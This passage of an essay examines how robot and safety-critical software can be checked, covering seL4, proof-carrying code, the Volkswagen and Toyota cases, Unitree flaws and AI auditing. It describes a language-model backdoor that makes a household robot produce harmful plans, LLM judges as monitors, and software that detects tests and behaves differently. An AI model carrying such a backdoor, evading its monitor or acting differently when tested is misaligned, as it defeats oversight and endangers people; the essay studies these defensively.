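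A reader can confirm the limits without understanding the neural network. It is harder to judge whether they are adequate. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so it may already be crossing the line by the time a driver who needs a full second reacts. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car braking at the limit of 3.5 metres per second squared takes about 129 metres to stop. If a stationary lorry comes into view 100 metres ahead, openpilot can't stop in time even if it recognises the lorry at once. The driver, or the car's own emergency brake, has to brake harder. A higher limit would help in this case, but it would also let the neural network brake hard for a shadow when another car is close behind.

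In simplex terms, openpilot's safe controller is the human driver, and the microcontroller keeps the car in a state from which an attentive driver can recover. Because it relies on that driver, the design doesn't carry over to a robot that works alone in somebody's home. Owners can also replace the published safety code with their own version. Although comma.ai strongly discourages versions that weaken it, a pedestrian can't tell which version an approaching car is running.

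### Protecting the monitor from the model

Monitors also fail if something stops or alters them. Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the monitor, the guarantee no longer holds. A monitor that ran next to OM1 on the Thor computer would have this weakness, and OpenMind's update service might also be able to replace it.

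Separate hardware is one remedy. openpilot uses its microcontroller for this, and *S3A* (2012) describes moving the safe controller and the decision module to their own chip so that they keep working if malware infects the main processor. Nesti and colleagues kept everything on one chip but divided it with a hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems in isolation from each other. One part ran the neural network under Linux, and the other ran the monitor and controlled the sensors and motors. This saves weight and power, but people then have to trust the hypervisor.

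seL4 is the best-known attempt to justify that trust. It is a microkernel, which means that it does only the work an operating system can't leave to ordinary programs, such as dividing up the memory and the processor's time. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at the Australian research institute NICTA announced a computer-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, whereas Linux has tens of millions. The proof had about 200,000 lines and took some 20 person-years, including the tools, compared with about two to design and write the kernel.

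The proof rules out whole classes of mistakes for every possible input. For example, the kernel can't read past the end of a block of memory, the mistake behind Heartbleed. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the verification found another 144. Later proofs showed that seL4 enforces its access rules, so a program can't change memory it has no permission to change. In 2013 researchers also proved, for one type of processor, that the binary matches the C code, so users don't need to trust the compiler, where Thompson had shown that malicious code could be hidden.

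The proof has assumptions, which its creators state openly:

- The hardware works as its documentation describes.
- The start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor) are correct, because the original proof didn't cover them.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't bypass the kernel.
- The specification describes what people want. It had about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code, so reading it is a substantial job too.

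The proofs also don't rule out one program learning another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. They cover only the kernel, so seL4 will protect the monitor's code and data even if the monitor contains the wrong distance. Nesti and colleagues mention earlier work that used seL4 to separate trusted and untrusted software in drones. On a robot, seL4 could isolate a small monitor from OM1 and its language model, provided that the motors accept commands only from the monitor.

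### A proof that arrives with the program

Most buyers could never construct a proof like seL4's. But finding a proof is much harder than checking one, just as it takes some work to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 and only seconds to confirm that 83 × 97 does. George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University used this difference in 1996 for what they named proof-carrying code:

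1. The user publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may write only to a certain block of memory.
2. The supplier sends the binary together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The user's machine works out from the binary exactly what the supplier had to prove, and checks every step of the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the machine runs the program without further checks.

The user doesn't have to trust the supplier, its compiler or the network. If someone tampers with the binary on the way, the machine rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the altered program, in which case that program also obeys the policy. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because each proof concerns a single program. Necula and Lee tested the method on short programs that sort network traffic, and checking a proof took one to three milliseconds.

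A proof that a computer can check weakens the link between publication and trust. Unitree could in principle ship a binary with a proof that it never sends a motor more than a certain current, and the owner's computer could check the proof without anyone reading the source code. But the proof would cover only that property. Proving that the robot would not fall on a child would require a mathematical description of the robot's body, the floor and the child, and the proof would be only as reliable as that description.

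The checker must also be small enough to trust. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out that one commercial version of proof-carrying code relied on a component with about 23,000 lines of C. He and his colleagues later built a system in which people had to trust fewer than 3,000 lines. Linux also checks small programs that users load into its kernel, but it analyses them itself instead of requiring a proof from the supplier. That checker has grown to well over 10,000 lines, and security researchers have repeatedly found exploitable mistakes in it.

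### Can a bystander follow a readable program?

All of this helps experts and computers, but a passer-by who can't check a proof or read C might still understand a robot better if its program were displayed in a suitable form. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested this with a small tracked robot that searches for people. The robot followed a hand-written plan with six goals in order of priority, such as protecting its motors, avoiding obstacles and detecting a human. The researchers used software that drew the plan as a diagram and highlighted each part as the robot carried it out.

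In an online experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, and about half saw a version with the diagram. In a second experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot, with the diagram switched on for some periods and off for others. Everyone then answered questions such as what the robot was trying to do and why its lights flashed. The researchers scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 6. For the online experiment, they report that the marker didn't know who had seen the diagram.

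| | Video only (22 people) | Video and diagram (23) | Robot only (28) | Robot and diagram (27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, 0 to 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Thought the robot was "thinking" | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The diagram nearly doubled people's accuracy in both experiments, and the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0065 and p = 0.0013). They had no training, and nobody explained the diagram to them. Still, the average score was little more than half the maximum, and some people with science or engineering degrees had badly wrong ideas. One thought the robot might be about to throw something into a bucket. In the online experiment, people who saw the diagram gave much more accurate answers but were hardly more likely to say they understood the objective, so people's sense of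 whether they understand a robot is not a very good guide to whether they do.

Wortham and colleagues describe this kind of understanding as separate from verifying a robot's behaviour. The diagram shows what the robot is doing now, but an observer can't infer from it what the robot will do in a new situation. It also depends on a plan that somebody wrote by hand. The plain-language messages between OM1's modules look similar but are weaker evidence. Wortham's diagram highlighted the part of the program that was running, whereas a language model's message is another output of the model. A model with a backdoor could produce an innocent-looking message along with a harmful command.

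### Harm that depends on meaning

Researchers at Binghamton University planted a backdoor of this kind in a language model that turned requests into lists of steps for a household robot (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025, *MuTRAP*). The model continued to perform well on ordinary requests but produced a harmful plan when a trigger was present. In a laboratory demonstration, a robot that was supposed to cut a plastic apple "cut" a model hand instead. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, warns that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one that a third party has trained (quoted in Gadget, *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*).

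If the hand had belonged to a person, the distance rule would have stopped the arm, whatever the planner commanded and even if nobody had suspected a backdoor. This is the best argument for small monitors. But a home robot that stops whenever someone comes within 1.09 metres can't hand them a cup of tea. For closer work, factories use robots that limit the force of a collision, and Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. Whether a force is harmless depends on what the robot is holding. A push of 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five litres of water, causes a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 10 square centimetres. On a blade edge 5 centimetres long and a tenth of a millimetre wide, the same push causes a pressure of 1,000 newtons per square centimetre. The monitor would have to identify the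 object in the gripper as a knife to apply the right limit.

Other harms involve no dangerous movement. Suppose a robot's plan is to put someone's medicine in a cardboard box and, a few steps later, throw the box away. Its speed, force and distance from people may be safe throughout. The plan is harmful because the box contains medicine its owner needs, which the distance formula doesn't take into account.

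The Binghamton group's defence, described in *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), uses a second language model as a judge. The system first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. The judge then examines the plan one step at a time. After each accepted step, a language model updates the description, so the judge can take into account that the medicine is now in the box. If a step seems harmful, the robot stops.

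To test this, the researchers took 750 harmless household plans and created harmful versions by inserting actions such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. In the harder versions, several harmless steps separated the harmful ones. The table compares two methods, judging the whole plan at once and PROTEA's step-by-step method, for three of the six models tested. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

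| Judge | Recall, whole plan | Recall, step by step | Precision, whole plan | Precision, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

For these models, the step-by-step method mainly added false alarms. They flagged one robot that had only approached a bin and another that discarded clean towels. The method considerably helped the other three models, which had missed between 21% and 49% of the harmful plans when they judged each plan as a whole. For all six, the hardest plans to catch were those that disposed of important things such as keys or phones. None of these models is recent, so newer ones may do better.

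False alarms would be a bigger problem in a home, where almost every plan is harmless. If one plan in 10,000 were an attack and the judge wrongly stopped 1% of the harmless ones, the owner would see about 100 false alarms for every attack. Many people would soon start overriding the judge.

PROTEA also brings back the problem that a small monitor was meant to avoid, because its judge is a large model that nobody can read. Altaweel and colleagues assume that the defence has access to "a trusted LLM", but that model might have a backdoor too. Choosing a judge from a different supplier helps in the same way as Wheeler's second compiler, because an attacker would have to corrupt both models. Unlike two compilers, though, two models that nobody has tampered with will often disagree, so a disagreement wouldn't show tampering.

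A hand-written rule could also protect the medicine. Before the robot throws anything away, a short program could check a list of the object's contents and stop it if anything on the list is marked as important. This rule would be as easy to read as the distance rule. But somebody has to think of it before the accident, and a camera and a recognition model have to identify the medicine before the box closes. Altaweel and colleagues chose a language model partly because such rules need careful definitions and usually don't transfer well to new settings.

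A maker can combine the two, as long as the judge can only forbid actions and never overrule the distance or force limits. If someone corrupts both the planner and the judge, the robot may still throw away the medicine, but it can't swing its arm at full speed towards a person its sensors have detected.

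## How well can closed software be checked by outsiders and inspectors?

Most robots on sale run at least some software that their makers don't publish. The program that keeps the G1 upright is one example. People have examined closed software either by buying the machine and taking it apart without the maker's help, or by getting the source code from the maker and promising to keep it secret.

### A tunnel into a robot dog

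Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found an undocumented program while tinkering with their own Go1 robot dogs, an older Unitree model. It started whenever the dog did and opened a tunnel, a connection through which someone elsewhere could reach the dog and its owner's network, even behind a home router. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, anyone who found the tunnel service's web interface could, without logging in, see the dogs' locations and watch live video from those that were online. If the owner hadn't changed the factory password, an intruder could also control the dog. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been exposed at some point.

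The official entry for the flaw, AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), classifies it as hidden functionality, a standard category. AHA!, a group of security researchers, rated its severity 6.1 out of 10, or medium, although Axios calls the flaw critical.

Makris and Finisterre first told Unitree of their suspicion on Twitter on 2 December 2023. They published their evidence nearly 16 months later, on 21 March 2025. Two days after that, Unitree revoked the key that opened the tunnel. AHA! still advised owners to disable the program, because Unitree could issue a new key at any time.

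The discovery didn't settle why the tunnel was there. Makris told Axios that he couldn't tell whether it was a deliberate surveillance backdoor or the result of sloppy programming. Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the key, that its newer models were unaffected, and that many robots have such a service. The last point may explain why Unitree installed the tunnel, but not why it didn't tell its customers.

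### What the G1 was caught sending

In September 2025, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) reported that the G1 robot connected to two outside servers within seconds of starting and sent them a report every 300 seconds. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which sells security for robots, and the paper recommends that type of product as the remedy, so its evidence should be examined closely. On 9 September, the researchers recorded ten minutes of the robot's messages, capturing each one just before the robot encrypted it.

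| Type of data | Evidence that it left the robot |
|---|---|
| Battery, posture, joint torque and temperature, running programs, computer load | Present in the captured messages |
| Sound from the microphones | A program records it and shares it inside the robot, but the researchers describe no captured sound |
| Video | The robot has software that can stream to a cloud service, but the researchers describe no captured video |
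| Laser scans and position | Available to other programs on the robot, but not among the captured data |

The summary of Mayoral-Vilches's longer report lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmits, but in the joint paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concede that their limited inspection did not confirm this. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* then went further and reported that captured samples showed the robot sending sound and video.

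The amount of data makes that unlikely, at least for video. Mayoral-Vilches counted 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to the other in ten minutes, which averages about 2.9 kilobits per second. Even poor video at 500 kilobits per second would have come to 37.5 million bytes, about 175 times as much. Continuous speech is unlikely to have fitted either. But the robot's chat program has a separate connection to a third server, and a robot that sends no video for ten minutes may send some later, for example on command. The reports were about 4.6 kilobytes each, so two or three of them account for less than a tenth of the traffic.

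The researchers had to work around Unitree's defences to learn this much. They broke one of the two layers of encryption on the G1's configuration files, but had only partly broken the other after more than 500 attempts. This protection hinders thieves, but also owners who want to know what data the robot sends. Mayoral-Vilches gave the G1's security a B+ and called it a significant achievement.

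### How Unitree has responded

| Discovery | Reported to Unitree | Made public | Unitree's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel in the Go1 | December 2023, as a suspicion | March 2025 | Revoked the key two days after publication |
| Bluetooth flaw in the G1, H1, Go2 and B2 | May 2025 | September 2025 | Stopped replying in July, then announced fixes after publication |
| Two flaws in the G1's education version | About May 2026 | August 2026 | Repaired its cloud service and paid a reward |

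The Bluetooth flaw gave an attacker within radio range complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could have attacked others nearby. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Unitree wrote on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would deliver them soon.

In 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 and found two separate ways to take over PC1, the closed computer that runs its motion program. One started over Bluetooth. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives one flaw a severity of 8.7 and lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. Laflamme warned that an intruder could spy through the camera or switch off collision detection on a robot that weighs about 40 kilograms.

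Unitree behaved much better this time. According to Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026), the company repaired the weakness in its cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000, and Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal. The flaws in the robot itself are harder to repair. At the end of August, The Hacker News could not confirm any firmware release that fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). The Russian magazine Xakep reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems, but said it was unclear whether owners could get them.

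Keeping the code closed probably slowed the three people who found serious flaws, but it did not stop them. Laflamme could study the firmware partly because researchers had already broken its encryption. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a related flaw in how Unitree protects its updates, which might let an attacker alter them. Unitree ought to fix this flaw, but the fix may also make it harder for honest outsiders to read the next version of the firmware.

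A lack of reported flaws in other robots is also weak evidence that they have none. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to buy. Researchers like Makris may never get to examine expensive humanoids that a maker rents out in small numbers under contract.

### The cars that recognised the test

Outsiders can also test a machine without reading its code. Regulators have long tested car emissions this way. A driver follows a published speed profile with the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and instruments measure the exhaust. The main US city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Publishing the profile makes the test fair and repeatable, but it also lets carmakers program their cars to recognise the test.

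Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests, although some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving, and in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of cheating. *How They Did It*, a 2017 paper by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains how they found the cheating mechanism in the engine computer's firmware.

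They had no source code. They took some firmware from a website that Volkswagen runs for repair shops and some from car-tuning enthusiasts. The enthusiasts also trade internal documents from Bosch, which built the engine computer and wrote its code. The researchers couldn't be certain that these documents were genuine, so they checked important parts of them against the binaries. In the fully developed version, the deception worked roughly like this:

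1. When the engine starts, the software goes into test mode, provided that the air pressure and a few temperatures are within limits. The limits are so wide (the oil may be anywhere between −50 and 140 °C) that nearly every journey qualifies.
2. The software measures how long the car has been driving and how far it has gone.
3. It compares the distance with up to seven pairs of curves. Each pair gives the shortest and longest distance that a car could have covered by that moment in a particular official test.
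4. Once the car has strayed outside every pair at least once, the software switches to its normal driving mode, in which it can reduce measures that keep nitrogen oxides down.

A car in the official test takes 31 minutes to cover 17.77 kilometres and never leaves the curves, but a car on a motorway at 120 km/h covers that distance in about nine minutes and soon leaves them. The random search for a 64-bit trigger had at least some chance of success, whereas repeating the official test a million times would not have exposed the cheating, because the tester was supplying exactly the conditions under which the car behaved correctly.

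Reading the source code would not have made the discovery easy either. The variable that switched the modes was named "customer-specific acoustic condition", as if it concerned engine noise. The curves were constants that a carmaker could set for each model, not part of the program's logic, and Contag and colleagues found six firmware versions for the Amarok pickup in which somebody had deactivated them. The same code could therefore be harmless or deceptive depending on those constants, and a maker that published only the code would have left out the evidence.

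Once they understood the trick, the researchers wrote a tool to look for it automatically. The tool searches a binary for pairs of curve lookups that use the same time value, then checks whether the program compares the results with a distance. It was at least a hundred times faster than testing cars on rollers, and it found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 firmware versions. In 247 of them, the researchers confirmed that the outcome of the program's comparison changed the settings for exhaust recirculation, one of the main ways to reduce nitrogen oxides.

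The other 520 versions could still contain tricks, because the tool finds only those that resemble the one its authors had already worked out by hand. It doesn't look for timers, such as the one they found in the Fiat 500X, whose software reduced its emission controls after a certain time because official tests are short.

A robot maker could program its robots to recognise a published safety test and behave differently during it. If inspectors always use the same dummy on the same marked floor, a robot can recognise both through its camera. Varying the test helps, as measuring car emissions on the road did, but a tester can't vary everything, and even a small clue can distinguish a test from normal use. In the early 1990s, General Motors sold Cadillacs that ran on a richer, dirtier fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, while official tests took place with it off. The company paid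 an $11 million fine.

In *Volkswagen and Cheating Software*, Schneier concluded that carmakers should show their code to everybody and not only to regulators, because private laboratories had caught Volkswagen. The laboratories' success is a strong argument for letting outsiders investigate, but a weaker one for publishing source code, because they managed without it. They needed a car, the binaries, some leaked documents and legal permission, which was in doubt at the time. Two months before accusing Volkswagen, the EPA had opposed a copyright exemption for people who wanted to examine car software, because it feared that owners would tamper with their emission controls. US copyright officials granted a limited exemption that October.

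### Two teams read Toyota's code

Inspectors with the maker's source code should be able to check software better than people who rely on leaked documents. Two teams with this access studied the 2005 Toyota Camry's electronic throttle, which turns the position of the accelerator pedal into engine power, and came to very different conclusions.

Thousands of American drivers had complained that their cars accelerated by themselves. In March 2010, at Congress's request, the national road safety agency, NHTSA, asked NASA whether electronics could be the cause. A NASA engineer told WardsAuto that the team had unrestricted access to Toyota's data and designs, including 280,000 lines of code. Michael Barr, a specialist in the software inside machines, examined the code for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over an Oklahoma crash that injured the driver of a Camry and killed her passenger. He testified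 in October 2013.

| | NASA, 2011 | Barr, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The road safety agency | The injured driver and the passenger's family |
| Question | Can electronics explain the reported incidents? | Was the software defective, and did it probably cause this crash? |
| Time | Ten months for 30 engineers, including work on hardware | About 18 months for a small team, mostly on the software |
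| Access | Source code, circuit designs and Toyota's data | Source code in a guarded room, and NASA's earlier results |
| Finding | No software flaw that would open the throttle wide | Defects that could leave the throttle open without the safeguards reacting |
| What the public can read | A report with some passages blacked out | Testimony and slides, but not the full report |

NASA's engineers examined Toyota's software thoroughly. Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software* names the three static-analysis tools they used. NASA's software appendix, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, also covers simulations, calculations of the longest time each task could take, and model checking, in which a tool explores every sequence of events in a simplified version of the program.

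The complaints also suggest that the software was not the cause. IEEE Spectrum reports that NASA's team counted 9,698 incidents of unintended acceleration in the agency's records for 2000 to 2010, of which 3,054 involved Toyotas. Complaints rose when the problem was in the news, but not noticeably when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle. This is good evidence against a common software fault, but a fault that caused a handful of crashes among millions of cars would not show up in these figures.

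Barr described a fault of that rare kind. The throttle computer ran several tasks in turn, and one of them, known in court as Task X, both set the throttle and carried out many of the safeguards. If a memory error stopped this task, the throttle could stay where it was, and much of the code that should have detected this would have stopped too. This is why a safety monitor is supposed to be separate from the program it monitors. In tests on a car, stopping the task led to a loss of throttle control. If the driver was already braking, the remaining safeguard might not have reacted until they took their foot off the brake, which few people would do in a car that is speeding up.

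The two teams also had different information about how likely such a memory error was. Toyota had calculated that the program used at most 41% of its stack, the memory in which running functions keep their temporary data. Barr's team found that Toyota had left things out and that the figure could reach 94%, even without counting functions that call themselves. If the stack overflows, it overwrites adjacent memory, including data the computer needs to keep its tasks running. NASA had also understood that the main memory could detect and correct its own errors, but Barr testified that in the 2005 Camry it could not.

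The two results conflict less than the headlines suggested. Ray LaHood, the transport secretary, announced that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas", according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. NASA's engineers had not gone that far. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) warns that a lack of proof that the throttle system was at fault did not clear it. Barr showed that the software could fail in this way, but not that it had done so in Oklahoma, since a stopped task would have left no trace. The jury only had to decide what was more likely than not. It awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jurors could consider further damages.

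Barr was working for one side, so it would help if a third team could check his work, but nobody can do so without Toyota's permission or a court order. After the first review, Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that has worked for plaintiffs' lawyers, had already complained that the road safety agency had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to find out how it and NASA had reached their conclusions.

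### The British centre for Huawei's code

Both reviews of Toyota ended after a year or two, but Britain tried to make this kind of inspection permanent. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010 to examine the Chinese company's equipment for British telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but the staff held British security clearances and had access to Huawei's source code. From 2014 an oversight board, later chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, published an annual report on the evaluation centre's work.

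The inspectors were good at finding ordinary mistakes and judging how carefully Huawei worked. They reported hundreds of vulnerabilities and other problems to the company. According to the board's 2019 report, they found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, in four different versions, in the software of one mobile base station. If someone discovers another flaw like Heartbleed, developers have to find and replace every affected copy. Access to the source code helped here, because an outsider testing the base station over the network would have little chance of noticing the duplicate copies.

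But the inspectors couldn't show that the code they read was the code in use. They could not reliably reproduce the binaries that Huawei had supplied to British networks, because Huawei's build process was too complicated and poorly controlled. In 2019 the board wrote that the attempt had exposed wider flaws in the process, which Huawei would have to correct before anyone could match source and binary on a large scale. Reproducible builds would have solved most of this problem, but they are hard to add to a large body of old code.

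The board therefore offered only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks from Huawei's equipment. The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects the inspectors found. That judgment could not rule out a backdoor in a binary that nobody had matched to its source. Bad engineering also makes a backdoor easier to hide, because a planted flaw looks like the accidental ones.

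In July 2020 the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei equipment for 5G networks after the end of that year and told them to remove what they had by 2027. The immediate reason was American sanctions, which would force Huawei to redesign its products around different chips. Officials judged that they could no longer vouch for products whose components had changed so much. Inspectors had spent ten years learning about particular versions in detail, and much of that knowledge would not have applied to the next ones.

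### Evaluators inside AI laboratories

AI companies have often given outside evaluators less access than Toyota gave NASA. In 2024, most outside audits of leading models consisted of sending prompts and reading the answers. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that year, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that searches for harmful inputs work much better when the auditor has the model's weights. An auditor with the weights can also train a copy a little further to see whether the model has abilities it doesn't normally show.

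Casper and colleagues also asked for "outside-the-box" access, meaning the training data, the documentation and the results of the company's own tests. The Volkswagen case supports this request, because the researchers in that case relied heavily on Bosch's documents. Companies worry that auditors might leak a model worth billions. Casper and colleagues answered that auditors can work at the company's offices, or run their tools on its servers without holding a copy of the weights.

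In later auditing experiments, searching the training data was very productive, while several tools for examining a model's internals added little. These results support the request for records more clearly than the request for weights. But the basic complaint still holds, because a company that gives evaluators a finished model for two weeks controls what they can find.

An evaluator who works inside the company might avoid this. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded outside evaluators as the first of three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to it whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of that month, both companies signed a White House accord that provides for outside auditors, but the Associated Press and others reported that it was voluntary. As of early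 October, the evaluators' position depended on promises that the companies could withdraw.

The centre in Banbury is probably the closest precedent for these arrangements. Huawei paid the inspectors, but a board led by British officials published the conclusions, including some very unwelcome to the company. An embedded evaluator whom the laboratory selects, pays and can dismiss is in a weaker position, however much access the laboratory grants. It also matters whether evaluators may publish a finding over the company's objection, and whether they can confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use.

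### Publication and inspection on five points

| | Published code | Confidential inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reader? | Readers choose themselves, and there may be none | The maker, a regulator, a court or one side in a lawsuit |
| How deep does access go? | As far as the maker publishes | Potentially to constants, weights, design documents, test records and staff |
| Can readers publish what they find? | Yes | Only as far as the agreement or the court allows |
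| Can others repeat the check? | Yes, if they have the same version and tools | Only people whom the maker or a court admits |
| Does the check cover updates? | If the maker publishes each one and users can match it to the binary | If the inspectors stay, or come back for each one |

Inspection is usually more thorough than public review, and it guarantees that at least one competent person reads the code, which publication doesn't. But everyone else has to trust that person. A defence expert with confidential access to New York's DNA software found the undisclosed step, but other researchers could measure its effect only after the judge had released the code.

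Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* that different audiences need different information, so a company might publish its error rates but show its code only to regulators. They write about systems that make decisions about people, such as job applicants, and treat the companies and agencies that run these systems as agents of the public. These agents have their own interests, and may call something a trade secret because it is embarrassing. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want regulators to treat claims of secrecy as open to challenge, and to count unequal error rates between groups as one reason to demand more information.

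For robots, this would mean that Unitree publishes how often its robots fall or hit someone and lets inspectors read the motion program. This division seems sensible and much better than the present situation. But the reliability of published error rates depends on how they are measured. Volkswagen's emission figures were in effect published error rates, and they were accurate only for the conditions of the test. Someone independent has to collect the figures in ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did when they measured emissions on the road.

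Updates are a problem for both methods. The Volkswagen software changed repeatedly over the years. A version that Contag and colleagues date to December 2014, when Californian regulators were already investigating, also checked whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, which is unnecessary when a car is tested on rollers. An inspector who had approved an earlier version would not have known about this check. A robot maker could at least make such changes visible with a transparency log. It would then have to pay inspectors to read each update before release, or keep the safety-critical part small enough that it rarely needs updating. Urgent repairs would be difficult to handle this way, since owners of a G1 with a known Bluetooth flaw would not want to wait three months for an inspector to read the fix.

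## What do safety standards and laws ask to see?

Engineers had to judge whether software was safe long before any robot maker published its code, and almost nothing in their standards depends on publication. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and the standards for cars, trains and factory machines largely follow its approach. It covers functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system acting correctly, for example by stopping a robot arm when someone opens a gate. The work goes roughly like this:

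1. Engineers list the hazards and estimate how badly and how often each could hurt someone.
2. For each hazard they can't design away, they define a safety function, such as stopping the arm within 0.3 seconds when a scanner detects a person.
3. They give the function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, which limits how often it may fail dangerously.
4. Developers write the software under a controlled process. They connect each requirement to code and to a test, follow coding rules and keep records of their reviews. Higher levels demand stricter methods.
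5. An assessor who took no part in the work judges the result.

Many industries use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The assessor may well read the source code, but does so alongside the hazard analysis. Someone who downloads a robot's code can see that it stops at a certain distance from people, but not which accidents its developers considered or why they thought that distance was enough.

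Testing alone could hardly justify the higher levels. If a function fails dangerously λ times an hour on average, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing dangerously is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, testers need about 3/λ hours without a dangerous failure, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than one in | Failure-free testing needed |
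|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| 2 | 1 million hours | 3 million hours (340 years) |
| 3 | 10 million hours | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 100 million hours | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |

A maker with 1,000 robots that each work ten hours a day could collect three million hours in 300 days, but only if the software stayed the same. An update in the ninth month would in principle restart the count.

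This process is good at catching mistakes but much weaker against deceit, because a dishonest maker can keep perfect records and the maker usually chooses and pays the assessor. It would still make some functions harder to hide. For example, the step that discarded data in New York's DNA program was not part of the method the laboratory had described, so an assessor who compared the code with the requirements should have noticed it.

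Neural networks fit the process badly because nobody can trace one of Qwen3-30B's weights to a requirement. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above. Developers usually keep the network out of the safety function and use a small conventional monitor for it instead.

### The robot standards

ISO 10218:2025 applies this approach to industrial robots. It spells out functional-safety requirements that the previous edition partly left implied, and adds cybersecurity requirements. Many of a robot's safety functions must be about as reliable as level 2 in the table. The maker proves this with calculations, tests and documents.

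ISO 13482 applies more closely to Liphardt's robot on the pavement. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants and exoskeletons, and its revision widens the scope to service robots in general. The standard treats a wrong decision by the robot as a hazard in itself, so the maker has to make such decisions rarer or limit the harm they can do. Verification methods include measurements, practical tests and examining the software. The maker's engineers or a testing laboratory examine the software, and neither ISO standard requires anyone to publish code.

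### Certifying Linux

Open projects have trouble meeting these standards even when their code is excellent. Thousands of people have contributed to Linux without starting from a hazard analysis for a robot. Most of the kernel has no written requirements in the form an assessor expects, and a new version appears every nine or ten weeks. A company that wants to use Linux in a safety function can't redo three decades of development under a controlled process.

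IEC 61508 allows a company to use existing software if it shows that the software has worked reliably in comparable use, or has it assessed after the fact. The industry project SIL2LinuxMP spent several years trying to get Linux to safety integrity level 2 by assessing its development retrospectively, but ended without a certificate. Linux's public development archives were useful evidence because they record who reviewed which change, but they couldn't supply the missing requirements.

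The Linux Foundation launched ELISA (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications) in 2019 with companies including Toyota and the robot maker KUKA. Its members work out what a particular product needs from the Linux kernel, trace which parts of the kernel the product uses, and write some of the missing requirements, but ELISA does not certify Linux. One of their examples is a warning light on a car's dashboard screen. Linux draws the symbol, and a separate check puts the display into a safe state if the symbol is missing or wrong. Developers then have to trust Linux much less, just as they have to trust a robot's planner less when a monitor checks it.

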